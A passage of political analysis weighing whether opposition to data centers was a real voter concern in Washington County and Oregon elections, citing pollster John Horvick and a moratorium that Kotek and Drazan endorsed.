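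These examples make it less likely that the candidates in Washington County invented an issue voters did not care about. But they are evidence of what strategists believed, and strategists can be wrong about what affects how people vote. The contests in Ohio and Wisconsin were between parties and involved other national issues, so even their results would be a poor guide to a contest between two Democrats.

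They do suggest that the issue didn't consistently favor either party and could hurt whichever candidate looked friendlier to the industry. John Horvick of DHM told Nanguneri that Oregonians did not want candidates who were enthusiastic about bringing in more data centers. Politicians could respond by changing position, as Kotek and her Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, both did when they endorsed a moratorium on September 8. Only a week earlier, Treece had declined to support a county moratorium.
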